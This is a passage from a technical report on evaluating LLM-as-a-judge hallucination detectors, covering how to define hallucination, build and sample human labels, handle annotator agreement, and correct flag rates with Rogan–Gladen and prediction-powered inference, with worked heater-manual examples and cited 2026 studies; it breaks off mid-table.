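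For the fourth row, the saved logs would show whether the model had a source. If they contain a product data sheet that lists EN 60335, it did, and the judge wasn't given enough of the reference text. If the logs contain nothing about the standard and the heater does meet it, the model added a true statement from elsewhere. Some human annotators would still label that a hallucination, but it would not be a fabrication. If the heater has never passed the tests, the answer makes a false safety claim about a real standard, which could harm a customer more than a made-up standard number would.

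## Building human labels to test a judge

Suppose the claim that the X200 meets EN 60335 is true but the manual doesn't support it. An annotator who checks faithfulness to the manual will mark the claim as a hallucination, while one who checks factual correctness will accept it. The judge's measured sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on which standard the annotators use, so the developer should choose one before labelling starts.

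### Writing the definition first

A written definition of hallucination has to state which text the answers are checked against and whether a true claim that is missing from that text counts as a hallucination. It also needs rules for awkward cases, such as refusals, reasonable inferences and claims that nobody can verify.

Valjakka and colleagues wrote rules of this kind for their 900 question–answer pairs, which they labelled for factual correctness. Annotators picked out the specific claims in each answer and compared them with the reference answer. If the reference answer did not settle a claim, they looked it up in public sources such as Wikipedia. The rules came with worked examples, including these four for the question "What is the capital of France?", with the reference answer "Paris":

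| Answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris, the capital of France." | Sound | The added phrase is true |
| "Paris, founded in 1887." | Hallucinated | The date is false |
| "Lyon." | Hallucinated | It contradicts the reference answer |
| "I am not sure." | Sound | It makes no false claim |

The last example shows why such rules are necessary. Without guidance, an annotator might mark "I am not sure" as wrong because it is unhelpful. A judge that correctly left it unflagged would then lose a point.

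Annotators can also record both whether the reference text supports, contradicts or omits each claim and whether the claim is true, false or unknown. The developer can then work out labels under either definition without a second round of labelling. The heater's safety claim would be labelled "absent", and also "unknown" until someone found a certificate.

### True additions and short reference answers

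To find out how much true additions matter, Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both annotators had called sound. A language model cut each answer down to its core by only deleting words. People then checked that each core still gave the same answer to the question, and rejected two. The remaining 138 averaged 15.6 words, down from 48.4.

GPT-5-mini judged both versions against the short reference answers. Its prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicted or did not support. The model flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Shortening the answers removed 45 flags and added 4.

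One answer correctly named *The Catcher in the Rye* as J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, then gave its publication date and described its plot. The reference answer contained only the title. GPT-5-mini flagged the full answer but accepted the title alone.

If the developer wants to know whether answers are true, that flag and the other 72 are errors. In a task that calls for faithfulness, such as summarisation, it is right to flag a true addition. GPT-5-mini was following its instructions in either case. It would be a mistake to apply those instructions to a reference text that is only a few words long and was not written as a complete account of the subject.

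The experiment does not explain the remaining 32 flags. The people who checked the shortened answers did not look for additions, so some answers may still have contained them.

Changing the definition in the prompt improved GPT-5-mini's agreement with the human labels far more than adding detail did. With a short prompt about faithfulness, kappa was 0.409. A short prompt about factual correctness raised it to 0.714, and adding a decision tree to that prompt raised it slightly further, to 0.739. Adding a similar decision tree to the faithfulness prompt lowered kappa to 0.305.

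Judges also interpret the same prompt differently. Given the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the main annotator had called sound, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84. Claude looks much better by these labels, but it may have been ignoring the instruction to use only the reference answer. The researchers did not collect labels for faithfulness, which could reverse this ranking.

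### Tasks that call for inference

Some answers are supposed to go beyond the reference text. After a consultation, a doctor writes a SOAP note, which records what the patient reported, what the doctor found, an assessment and a plan. If a patient describes burning pain in the upper abdomen and takes antacids, the note may give a peptic ulcer as the likely cause even though nobody mentioned an ulcer.

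In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) tested two judges on model-written notes from 100 consultations. One judge flagged every claim that the transcript did not state explicitly. The other accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and inferences that a trained clinician would draw, but still flagged contradictions and details with no basis, such as a family history of diabetes when the patient had reported no family history.

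| Who decided | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Literal judge | 35.2% |
| Judge that allowed inference | 9.1% |
| Human annotators | 10.4% |

The literal judge's definition clearly did not suit the task. But changing the definition may not explain the whole drop, because the second judge also received entries from a medical knowledge base and checked each claim against facts from every section of the note.

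The similar rates in the last two rows also do not show that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. Among 1,000 claims, a judge could flag 91 and people could flag 104 with none in common. Measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity requires comparing the labels claim by claim.

Rules can also allow a judge to infer too much. The second judge accepted stock phrases such as "in no acute distress" when they fitted the overall picture, but some doctors might object to a note that records an observation nobody mentioned. The researchers, who work for the clinical-software company Augnito, wrote the looser rules after seeing the literal judge's results. It is safer if the people who will sign the notes agree on the rules before they see any flags, because it is tempting to loosen a definition until the rate looks acceptable.

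### Sampling flagged and unflagged answers

The human-labelled sample needs to include both answers the judge flagged and answers it didn't. Labelling only the flagged answers measures the judge's precision but not its sensitivity, because the hallucinations it missed are all among the unflagged answers.

In this constructed example, a judge has flagged 1,000 of 10,000 answers. People label 200 flagged and 200 unflagged answers, chosen at random.

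| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Answers people labelled | 200 | 200 |
| Hallucinated among those labelled | 150 | 10 |
| Estimated hallucinated among all answers | 750 | 450 |

The last row scales the sample up to the full set, which gives a sensitivity of 750/(750 + 450), or 62.5%. The judge left 8,550 of the estimated 8,800 sound answers unflagged, so its specificity is 97.2%.

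Without the scaling, both figures would be badly wrong. The judge flagged 150 of the 160 hallucinations among the 400 labelled answers, so its sensitivity would appear to be 94%, while its specificity would appear to be only 79%. The sample includes one in five flagged answers but only one in 45 unflagged ones, so it underrepresents both the hallucinations the judge missed and the sound answers it accepted.

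The sensitivity estimate is also imprecise because it depends heavily on the ten hallucinations found in the sample of 200 unflagged answers. The true share of hallucinations among unflagged answers could plausibly be from 2.7% to 9.0%, which puts sensitivity between about 48% and 75%. Extra labelling should therefore go mostly to unflagged answers, even though annotators will find few hallucinations in them.

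To find enough hallucinations for TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept questions on which one model's answer shared very few words with the correct answer, then had two other models answer them. About 35% of those answers contained hallucinations. The filter saves annotators' time, but a judge's precision on such a set does not carry over to ordinary use, where hallucinations may be rarer. The filter may also leave out hallucinations that closely resemble the correct answer.

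### Comparing with the commonest answer

Developers should report a judge's accuracy next to the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common label. In the constructed example, a program that labeled every answer sound would be right 88% of the time, while the judge is right 93% of the time.

The comparison can expose a judge that has learned almost nothing about the items. Of Valjakka and colleagues' 900 answers, 55.4% were sound. GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt agreed with the human labels on 57.2%, hardly better than calling everything sound. With the factual-correctness prompt, it agreed on 86.3%. (Both figures are calculated from the paper's error counts.)

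The most common label can differ between datasets in the same benchmark. People marked 72.3% of the answers to HotpotQA questions as hallucinated, but only 30.3% of the answers to TriviaQA questions. A judge that flagged every answer would therefore be right about 72.3% of the HotpotQA answers and 30.3% of the TriviaQA answers, so each dataset needs its own baseline.

### Labelling blind and more than once

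Annotators need the question, the whole answer and the same reference text the judge had. They should see flagged and unflagged answers in random order, without the judge's verdict, quotations or confidence. At least two people should label each item independently.

One annotator is not enough, especially when the reference is long. For TRIVIA+, whose passages average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000, Chen and colleagues trained 18 fluent English speakers over two rounds, checking their work and giving them feedback. At the end of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

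Agreement helps, but less than it would if people made unrelated mistakes. With two possible labels, two independent annotators who are each right 77% of the time would be right in about 92% of the cases where they agree:

0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.92

The annotators had four labels to choose from, so two of them should be even less likely to pick the same wrong one. The lower figure of 89% suggests that some items misled both annotators in the same way, and a second opinion does not remove such errors.

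Chen and colleagues collected more votes on difficult sentences. In the first round, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. The researchers then removed the weakest annotators using the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's error rates from the pattern of agreement with the others. Three people labelled each remaining item.

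A third person, or the two annotators in discussion, has to settle the remaining disagreements. The developer should keep the original labels, because agreement figures are meaningful only if the annotators worked independently. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators agreed on 271 of 300 answers before any discussion (90.3%, kappa 0.808). Agreement was lower on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions (kappa 0.690), than on HotpotQA (0.832). Reporting only the overall figure would hide the weaker labels on TruthfulQA.

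### What wrong labels do to a judge's score

If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a judge whose true accuracy is a will appear to have an accuracy of:

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the human labels are wrong, a judge that is right 95% of the time will score only 86% against them, and even a perfect judge will score only 90%.

Chen and colleagues tested this by flipping 15% of their labels at random. Their basic judge's measured accuracy fell from 74.9% with the clean labels to 66.4%, close to the 67.4% that the formula predicts.

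Human mistakes are not random, however. The researchers also introduced errors by replacing majority labels with the votes of annotators who had disagreed. With the same 15% of labels changed, the judge scored 70.7% or 72.4%, depending on how they chose the votes. They suggest that people's mistakes fall mostly on hard items, where the judge is often wrong too, so some of its errors count as correct.

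Labels from a language model can distort the score much more, and in the judge's favour. A judge whose prompt included three worked examples had an accuracy of 73.8% against human labels and 93.0% against labels written by a language model, although the two sets of labels matched only 74.9% of the time. The language model's labels appear to have come from the same judge without the worked examples, so the test mostly measured how consistently one model makes the same mistakes.

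### When people see the judge's case

Labelling everything by hand is slow, so some researchers have models judge first and ask people to review only the disagreements. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* with two older sets of labelled news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each compared every summary with its article, gave a reason for its verdict and quoted the first hallucinated words it found.

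Two of the paper's authors adjudicated all 41 QAGS-C summaries on which the two models and the original label did not all agree, and the first 100 of 242 such summaries from SummEval. In 84 of these 141 cases, both models disagreed with the original label. The adjudicators agreed with the models in 71% of those cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

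| Dataset | Both models' verdict | Cases | Adjudicators sided with the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-C | Hallucinated | 10 | 9 |
| QAGS-C | Sound | 11 | 6 |
| SummEval | Hallucinated | 34 | 34 |
| SummEval | Sound | 29 | 21 |

The adjudicators upheld 43 of the 44 joint flags but only 27 of the 40 joint clearances. One explanation is that the original annotators missed real errors, which is easy to do when a summary gets a single detail wrong.

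Another is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one hears. The adjudicators worked separately at first, but both saw the original label and the models' reasons and quotations. A flag comes with an argument that particular words are wrong, while a clearance has no such words to point to. Atasoy and colleagues themselves suggest that seeing this material can influence decisions.

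The adjudicators rejected a third of the summaries that the models had jointly cleared, so they did not simply defer to the models. They tended to agree with whichever side reported an error. When only GPT-5 Mini labelled a summary free of hallucination, they agreed with it in just 1 of 19 cases, and in those cases Gemini had supplied a quotation for them to check. They chose "hallucinated" in 107 of all 141 decisions.

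Two other features of the review favoured the models. The adjudicators used their own ideas of what counts as a hallucination, so some changed labels may reflect a stricter definition rather than a mistake by the original annotators. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the final label was the majority of five votes: theirs, the original label and the verdicts of both models. The adjudicators' votes then cancelled out, so the label changed whenever both models had disagreed with it.

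After the review, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%. Part of such a gain comes from the method itself, because changing a label that both models dispute can only raise their scores. Nobody reviews the cases where both models make the same mistake as the original label.

A developer can measure anchoring by showing the judge's argument to a random half of the adjudicators and hiding it from the rest. The developer can also plant some false flags with plausible reasons and count how many the adjudicators accept.

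### Who relabelled RAGTruth

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, reviewed labels on a larger scale, using 2,675 answers from RAGTruth. An unnamed language model, which they call an auditor, picked out the 1,546 answers where its judgement differed from the original annotation. Two authors then reviewed each of these separately and decided the new labels, resolving disagreements by discussion.

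The new annotations differ from the old ones on 1,546 answers. In 676 of these, the original annotators had marked no hallucination at all. The review added 3,540 marked passages, which the researchers sorted by type:

| Type of error | Share of new passages |
|---|---|
| Generalisation that the source does not support | 38.6% |
| Error of number or logic | 25.4% |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% |
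| Background knowledge in place of the source | 8.1% |
| Other | 10.3% |

Some of the original omissions are plain mistakes that anyone can confirm by comparing two sentences. One source reported that 100 people had fallen ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gave 100 passengers and 5 crew. Another source named a plaintiff "Joe Doe", and the answer changed this to "John Doe". Other omissions are harder to judge. One answer called a country a "common route" to another, while its source described it only as the easiest place from which to enter.

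The figure of 1,546 is puzzling because it is both the number of answers that the auditor selected and the number that the reviewers changed. If both counts are correct, the reviewers never upheld the original annotation. Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators, by comparison, upheld the original label in 14 of the 84 cases where both models opposed it. Either Yu and colleagues' auditor was exceptionally accurate, or the reviewers tended to follow it. Yu and colleagues do not state whether the reviewers saw the auditor's verdicts, but if the reviewers knew how it had selected the answers, they knew that it objected to every one.

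The other 1,129 answers kept their old labels. The researchers checked 70 of them and found that more than 98% were correct, which means at most one error. One error in 70 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%, or nearly 90 wrong labels among the 1,129.

Other evidence suggests that RAGTruth's original annotators missed many hallucinations. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier project, RAGTruth++, in which two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the answers and the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865.

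These omissions affect earlier results. Kumar and colleagues counted complaints about RAGTruth answers as false when the original annotators had found no errors in those answers, but some of the complaints were probably right. Adding the missing labels can also change which label is most common. Yu and colleagues found about 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers as the original labels contained. If few answers were relabeled from hallucinated to sound, the hallucinated share rose from roughly 37% to 62%, and the accuracy of a program that called every answer sound would fall from above chance to below it.

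### Judge error or label error

When a judge and a human label disagree, either could be wrong, and the re-annotations show that old labels are wrong often enough to matter. Their exact error rate is much less certain, because the reviewers had reason to expect an error in the cases they examined.

The best evidence about a single item is a sentence in the reference that settles whether the claim is supported, as in the example of the 100 ill people. Agreement from another model is much weaker evidence. GPT-6 Astra and Jev both contradicted the human label on 66 LLM-AggreFact claims, but the models may have made the same mistakes or the labels may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

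If almost all the disagreements across many items come from the judge flagging answers that annotators called sound, the judge and the annotators may be using different definitions of hallucination. The developer can test this by changing the definition in the judge's prompt. When Valjakka and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4, its flags on sound answers fell from 381 to 76, while the number of hallucinations it missed rose from 4 to 47. Most of the original disagreement therefore came from the definition, not from careless labelling or an incapable judge.

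Their data on longer answers point more towards judge error. The three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Long answers are harder for people too, so some of those labels may be wrong. But the two people still agreed fairly well on the answers that had reached the length limit and broken off mid-text:

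| Compared with the main annotator | Kappa, complete answers | Kappa, cut-off answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-mini, factual-correctness prompt | 0.80 | 0.53 |

If unreliable labels were the main cause, the second annotator's agreement should have fallen about as far as the judge's. But only 87 of the cut-off answers had labels from both annotators, and the two may have shared habits that the judge lacked.

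The most direct test is to have new people label the disputed items without knowing that anyone disputed them:

1. Mix the disputed items with at least as many on which the judge and the old label agree.
2. Give them to new annotators in random order, with the written definition and the full reference but neither the old label nor the judge's verdict.
3. Ask for the reference sentence that decides each case, or a note that the annotator searched and found none.
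4. Count how often the new labels side with the judge on the disputed items, and how often they overturn the undisputed ones.

If the new annotators side with the judge on 60 of 100 disputed items, the old labels were probably wrong in most of the disputes, and the judge's measured accuracy was too low. If they also overturn the labels on 10 of 100 undisputed items, the judge and the old labels share errors that a review of disagreements would have missed. The second count needs scaling up, because undisputed items usually far outnumber disputed ones.

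The new annotators may also disagree with one another about an item. In that case the definition may not cover the item, and counting it against either the judge or the old label is unfair. The developer can report the judge's scores with and without such items. If these disagreements lead to a change in the definition, people need to relabel the whole sample under the new wording, including the items nobody disputed.

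## What one flag is worth, and how flags become a rate

The probability that a flag is right depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which a developer measures against human labels. It also depends on the base rate, the share of answers that contain hallucinations.

### One judge, three base rates

Suppose a company has 1,000 answers about its heaters, and 100 of them are hallucinated. Its judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so it flags 80 of the hallucinated answers and 90 of the 900 sound ones. So 80 of its 170 flags, or 47%, are right.

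The company then improves its model until only 10 answers in 1,000 are hallucinated. The same judge now flags 8 of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 sound answers, so 8 of its 107 flags (7.5%) are right.

| Hallucinated, per 1,000 answers | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Hallucinated among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 280 | 65 | 81% | 10.7% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
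| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7.5% | 0.2% |

The top row has about the same share of hallucinations as the deliberately difficult TRIVIA+ set.

If S is sensitivity, C is specificity and π is the base rate, then:

precision = Sπ / [Sπ + (1 − C)(1 − π)]

This is easier to work out by hand with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of hallucination by S/(1 − C), which is 8 for this judge. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99.

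When hallucinations are rare, a judge's precision depends far more on its specificity than on its sensitivity. If 10 of 1,000 answers contained hallucinations, a judge with a specificity of 0.90 would have a precision of only 9%, even if it caught all 10. A judge with a specificity of 0.99 that caught only 8 would have a precision of 45%.

Citation checkers have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect faulty citations, estimates that if 1% to 2% of citations are faulty, even the best tool raises four or five false alarms for each faulty citation it finds. The base rate is uncertain because studies of real incidents tend to count affected papers rather than individual citations, and a paper with one faulty citation usually has many good ones.

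Flags with low precision can still save work. A person who reads the 107 flagged answers will find 8 of the 10 hallucinations, whereas 107 answers chosen at random would contain about one. But a program that deleted every flagged answer would also delete 99 that contain no hallucination.

### Too many flags at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools. Its judge models check samples of the tools' output and send flags to analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false flags filled the analysts' queue. Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second judge model re-examined those failures and confirmed only 6% of them. A vendor's update to the model behind one judge cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although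 the answers had not got worse.

The team made three changes across 21 judges:

- Many judges now run several times on the same answer, up to a maximum of five. A flag reaches the main queue only if every run fails the answer, and the first pass ends the series.
- Each judge uses whichever of three language models worked best for its task.
- The instructions reserve a failure for clear, serious cases. Some judges must also find that the fault dominates the response.

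The team tested the judges on 2,482 synthetic cases before and after the changes. The number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

The team also wrote 570 severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each judge, and had people review them, to check that the judges had not stopped noticing faults. The final judges flagged every one. This is weaker evidence for the judges with the fewest cases, since 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. All the failures were blatant, so the test doesn't measure how many moderate ones the judges now miss.

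Most of the 21 judges look for faults other than hallucination, such as excessive praise, an unsuitable reading level or poor handling of student safety. At least 30 of the 43 correct flags were for responses that were cut off or malformed. The two judges that come closest to checking for hallucination look for false factual claims and ungrounded claims. After the changes, flags for false claims fell from about 48 to 1, and flags for ungrounded claims from about 103 to none (calculated from the published percentages). Most of the 103 must have been false, since all 21 judges together had only 24 correct flags before the changes. But the totals don't rule out that some correct flags for hallucination were lost too.

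The improvement in precision is also hard to measure exactly. The team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the results. It used fixed rules to reject some of the earlier flags, but people checked all 88 later ones. The team did not test the three changes separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

### Why repeated runs help less than they should

Running a judge several times removes errors that vary from run to run. If the errors in each run were independent, requiring three flags in a row would cut this judge's false-positive rate from 0.10 to 0.10³, or 0.001. Its sensitivity would also fall, from 0.80 to 0.80³, or about 0.51. Requiring two flags out of three would improve both rates compared with a single run.

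In practice, many errors recur. Suppose 45 of the 900 sound answers contain a true detail that the manual lacks, and the judge flags all 45 on every run. The other 45 false flags fall at random among the remaining sound answers. Suppose too that the judge always catches 70 of the 100 hallucinations and catches each of the other 30 a third of the time. A single run still gives 80 correct and 90 false flags on average, but three runs no longer work nearly as well:

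| Rule | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| All three runs flag, independent errors | 51 | 1 | 98% |
| At least two of three runs flag, independent errors | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| All three runs flag, errors partly recur | 71 | 45 | 61% |

Further runs would never remove the last 45 false flags, because the prompt or the model causes them. Changing the instructions to allow true additions might remove them all. If the judge's settings make it give the same output every time, running it again has no effect.

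Different models on a panel should share fewer errors, but they will still share some, as GPT-6 Astra and Jev did on LLM-AggreFact. GauntletScore's rule that two readers must report a contradiction has the same limit. Two models may misread a sentence the same way, and all models will be wrong if the developer gives them an incomplete reference.

### A panel tested against doctors

The best way to test a panel of judge models is to compare it with people. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) did this in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, using AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Senior doctors picked three key facts, such as a new diagnosis or a change of treatment, for each of 30 patients. Ten judge models then decided by majority vote whether each summary included each fact. Seven doctors voted on the same questions, and their majority vote served as the standard.

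On summaries written with GPT-4o, the panel's agreement with the doctors' majority had a kappa of 0.81 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.92). Individual doctors, each compared with the majority of the other six, averaged 0.67. The interval for the difference is −0.01 to 0.29, so the panel's higher score could be due to chance, but the panel is unlikely to have been much worse than one doctor.

On summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the panel's kappa was 0.75, 0.02 above the doctors' average. The interval for that difference extends to −0.11, just past the 0.10 margin the researchers had set for calling the panel no worse than the doctors. On the GPT-4o summaries, a cheaper panel of three models also met this test.

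These results concern omissions, because the judges were looking for facts that should have been in the summary. The panel also looked for contradictions of the key facts and reported them at rates of 10% to 25%, depending on the system. In one case, it correctly flagged a summary that described a switch between two anticoagulants as the start of a new treatment. But the kappa figures don't cover contradictions, and checking three chosen facts would miss invented content about anything else, such as an allergy the patient doesn't have.

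### Five judges, one set of answers

Without human labels, a developer can see that judges disagree but not which judge is right. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five judges assessed two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students. Both models responded to the same 200 invented scenarios, and the judges flagged any response with a claim that was made up or unsupported by the scenario.

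| Judge | Granite coach flagged | Qwen coach flagged | Flags no other judge raised | Flags at least one other judge raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.5% | 14.0% | 2 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19.0% | 8 | 88% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.0% | 20.0% | 15 | 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39.0% | 39 | 68% |

Flag rates run from 3.5% to 39% across all judges and coaching models, and from 4.5% to 39% on the Qwen coach alone. The gap in flag rates between coaches also depends on the judge. It was 1 to 3.5 percentage points with four judges, which could be chance, and 17.5 points with GPT-6.1 Sol.

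GPT-6.1 Sol's 39 lone flags could be false alarms, or they could be hallucinations that the other four judges missed. At the other extreme, the Granite judge passed 79 of the 400 responses that at least two other judges had flagged. Some of the disagreement may come from the definition of hallucination, since a coach has to use clinical knowledge and a strict judge could flag any statement that draws on it as unsupported by the scenario.

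No dental hygiene expert graded the responses, and DeShong and colleagues present the results only as a screening step before expert review. Until experts review the responses, neither the 4.5% nor the 39% is a measured hallucination rate.

### Correcting the flag rate

A flag rate depends on both the true hallucination rate and the judge's errors, but a developer who knows how often the judge errs can estimate the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models.

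Let f be the share of answers the judge flags. It consists of correct flags on hallucinated answers and false flags on sound ones:

f = Sπ + (1 − C)(1 − π)

Multiplying out gives f = (S + C − 1)π + (1 − C), and solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

π = (f + C − 1) / (S + C − 1)

In the heater example, the judge flags 17% of the answers, so the corrected rate is (0.17 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07/0.70 = 10%, which is the true rate. With 10 hallucinations in 1,000 answers, the flag rate is 10.7% and the correction gives 1%.

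The uncorrected rates make the improvement look much smaller than it was. The company cut hallucinations by 90%, but the flag rate fell only from 17% to 10.7%. It could never fall below 10% on average, because the judge flags 10% of sound answers. With this judge, the flag rate overstates the true rate when fewer than a third of the answers are hallucinated and understates it when more than a third are.

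The correction depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. Suppose the developer's labelled sample had put specificity at 0.80 instead of 0.90:

(0.17 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = −0.03/0.60 = −5%

A negative rate is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. A judge with a specificity of 0.80 would flag 20% of sound answers, but this judge flagged only 17% of all answers. Small samples can easily produce such a mismatch. Smaller errors also distort the rate, but they are harder to notice because the result is still plausible. A specificity of 0.85 would give a hallucination rate of 3%, and 0.95 would give 16%.

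Some methods replace a negative result with zero. The developer should still report the original result, because a reader who sees only "0%" may conclude that the model never hallucinates.

### Which outcome counts as positive

Published figures for sensitivity and specificity may need to be swapped before they go into the formula, depending on which answers the paper counts as positive. Lee and colleagues count correct answers as positive, so their sensitivity is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, which this report calls specificity. Their specificity is the share of incorrect answers the judge rejects, which this report calls sensitivity.

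Under their coding, the heater judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. It accepts 83% of the answers, so the corrected share of sound answers is (0.83 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 = 90%, which agrees with a hallucination rate of 10%. But combining the flag rate of 17% with the swapped figures gives a hallucination rate of (0.17 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70, or −4%.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

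A corrected rate needs an interval that reflects both the number of answers judged and the number labelled by people. Let n be the number of answers judged, and let h and s be the numbers of hallucinated and sound answers in a separate labelled set. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[f(1 − f)/n + π²S(1 − S)/h + (1 − π)²C(1 − C)/s] / (S + C − 1)²

The 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the heater estimate is 10% ± 8.3 points, or roughly 2% to 18%. Lee and colleagues use a version that adjusts the counts for small samples. In their simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

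Judging more answers, even an unlimited number, would narrow the interval only to ± 7.6 points. More than 80% of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, because sound answers are common and even a small error in the false-flag rate affects all of them. Splitting the same 200 labels into 170 sound answers and 30 hallucinated ones would narrow the interval to ± 7.0 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first and using them to decide how to divide the rest.

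The denominator, S + C − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags sound and hallucinated answers equally often. It also equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so readers can calculate it for many published judges. The best checker on LLM-AggreFact in November 2026 had a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, which gives a J of 0.59.

When J is small, the correction magnifies every error. For the heater judge, whose J is 0.70, a two-point error in specificity moves the corrected rate by about 2.6 points. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60, J is 0.20 and the same error moves the rate by 8 to 10 points. With GPT-4o's single-verdict prompt in the FACTS tests, J was only 0.05, which is too small for any correction to recover a useful rate.

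### Using human labels more efficiently

Prediction-powered inference corrects the flag rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the answers, and the developer compares the judge's flag rate in that sample with the human rate. Suppose the judge flags 34 of 200 sampled answers, while people find 20 hallucinated. The judge's rate is 7 points too high. If it also flags 17% of the other answers, the developer subtracts 7 points and estimates that 10% are hallucinated.

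A variant called PPI++ lets the developer decide how much weight to give the judge:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate on the other answers − flag rate in the sample)

The judge has no influence when λ is 0, and the result is the same as in the basic method when λ is 1. The best value depends on how closely the judge's flags follow the human labels, and a program can estimate that value from the sample.

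Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for large samples the basic method has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight does better still. Applying their formulas to the heater example, with 1,000 judged answers and a separate random sample of 200 that people also labelled, gives these approximate 95% intervals:

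| Method | Estimated hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 10% ± 4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10% ± 7.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% ± 5.1 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 10% ± 3.6 points |

The 200 human labels give a more precise estimate of the hallucination rate on their own than when the developer uses them for the Rogan–Gladen correction. The judge improves the estimate only with PPI++, which gives it a weight of about 0.37, and the gain is modest. Most of the judge's flags are false at this base rate, so they are weak evidence of how many answers are hallucinated.

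Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate beats human labels alone. Under their condition, if 10% of answers are hallucinated, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 0.93 on both, even if it can judge an unlimited number of answers. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

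With less accurate judges, the widths of the methods' intervals can differ greatly. Chen and colleagues compared two judges' choices with human votes on three pairs of models, using labels for 10% of the votes. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

Rogan–Gladen remains valid even if the labelled set has a different share of hallucinations from the answers being measured, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A developer can therefore use a labelled set with extra hallucinations. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, prediction-powered estimates became biased when the two shares differed, but Rogan–Gladen estimates did not. If people can label a random sample of the answers being measured, PPI++ is the better choice.

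### Error rates from another model or dataset

A judge's error rates may differ between models, because some models' answers are harder to assess. Measuring the rates once and reusing them for every model would save a lot of labelling, but it can distort comparisons. Suppose a second heater model also hallucinates in 10% of its answers but adds more true details that the manual lacks, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.85. The judge will flag 21.5% of its answers. Correcting that figure with the old specificity of 0.90 gives 16.4% instead of 10%, so the second model looks much worse than the first.

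*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case in biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges assessed correctness rather than hallucination, but the correction works the same way. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the difference estimated with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
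|---|---|---|
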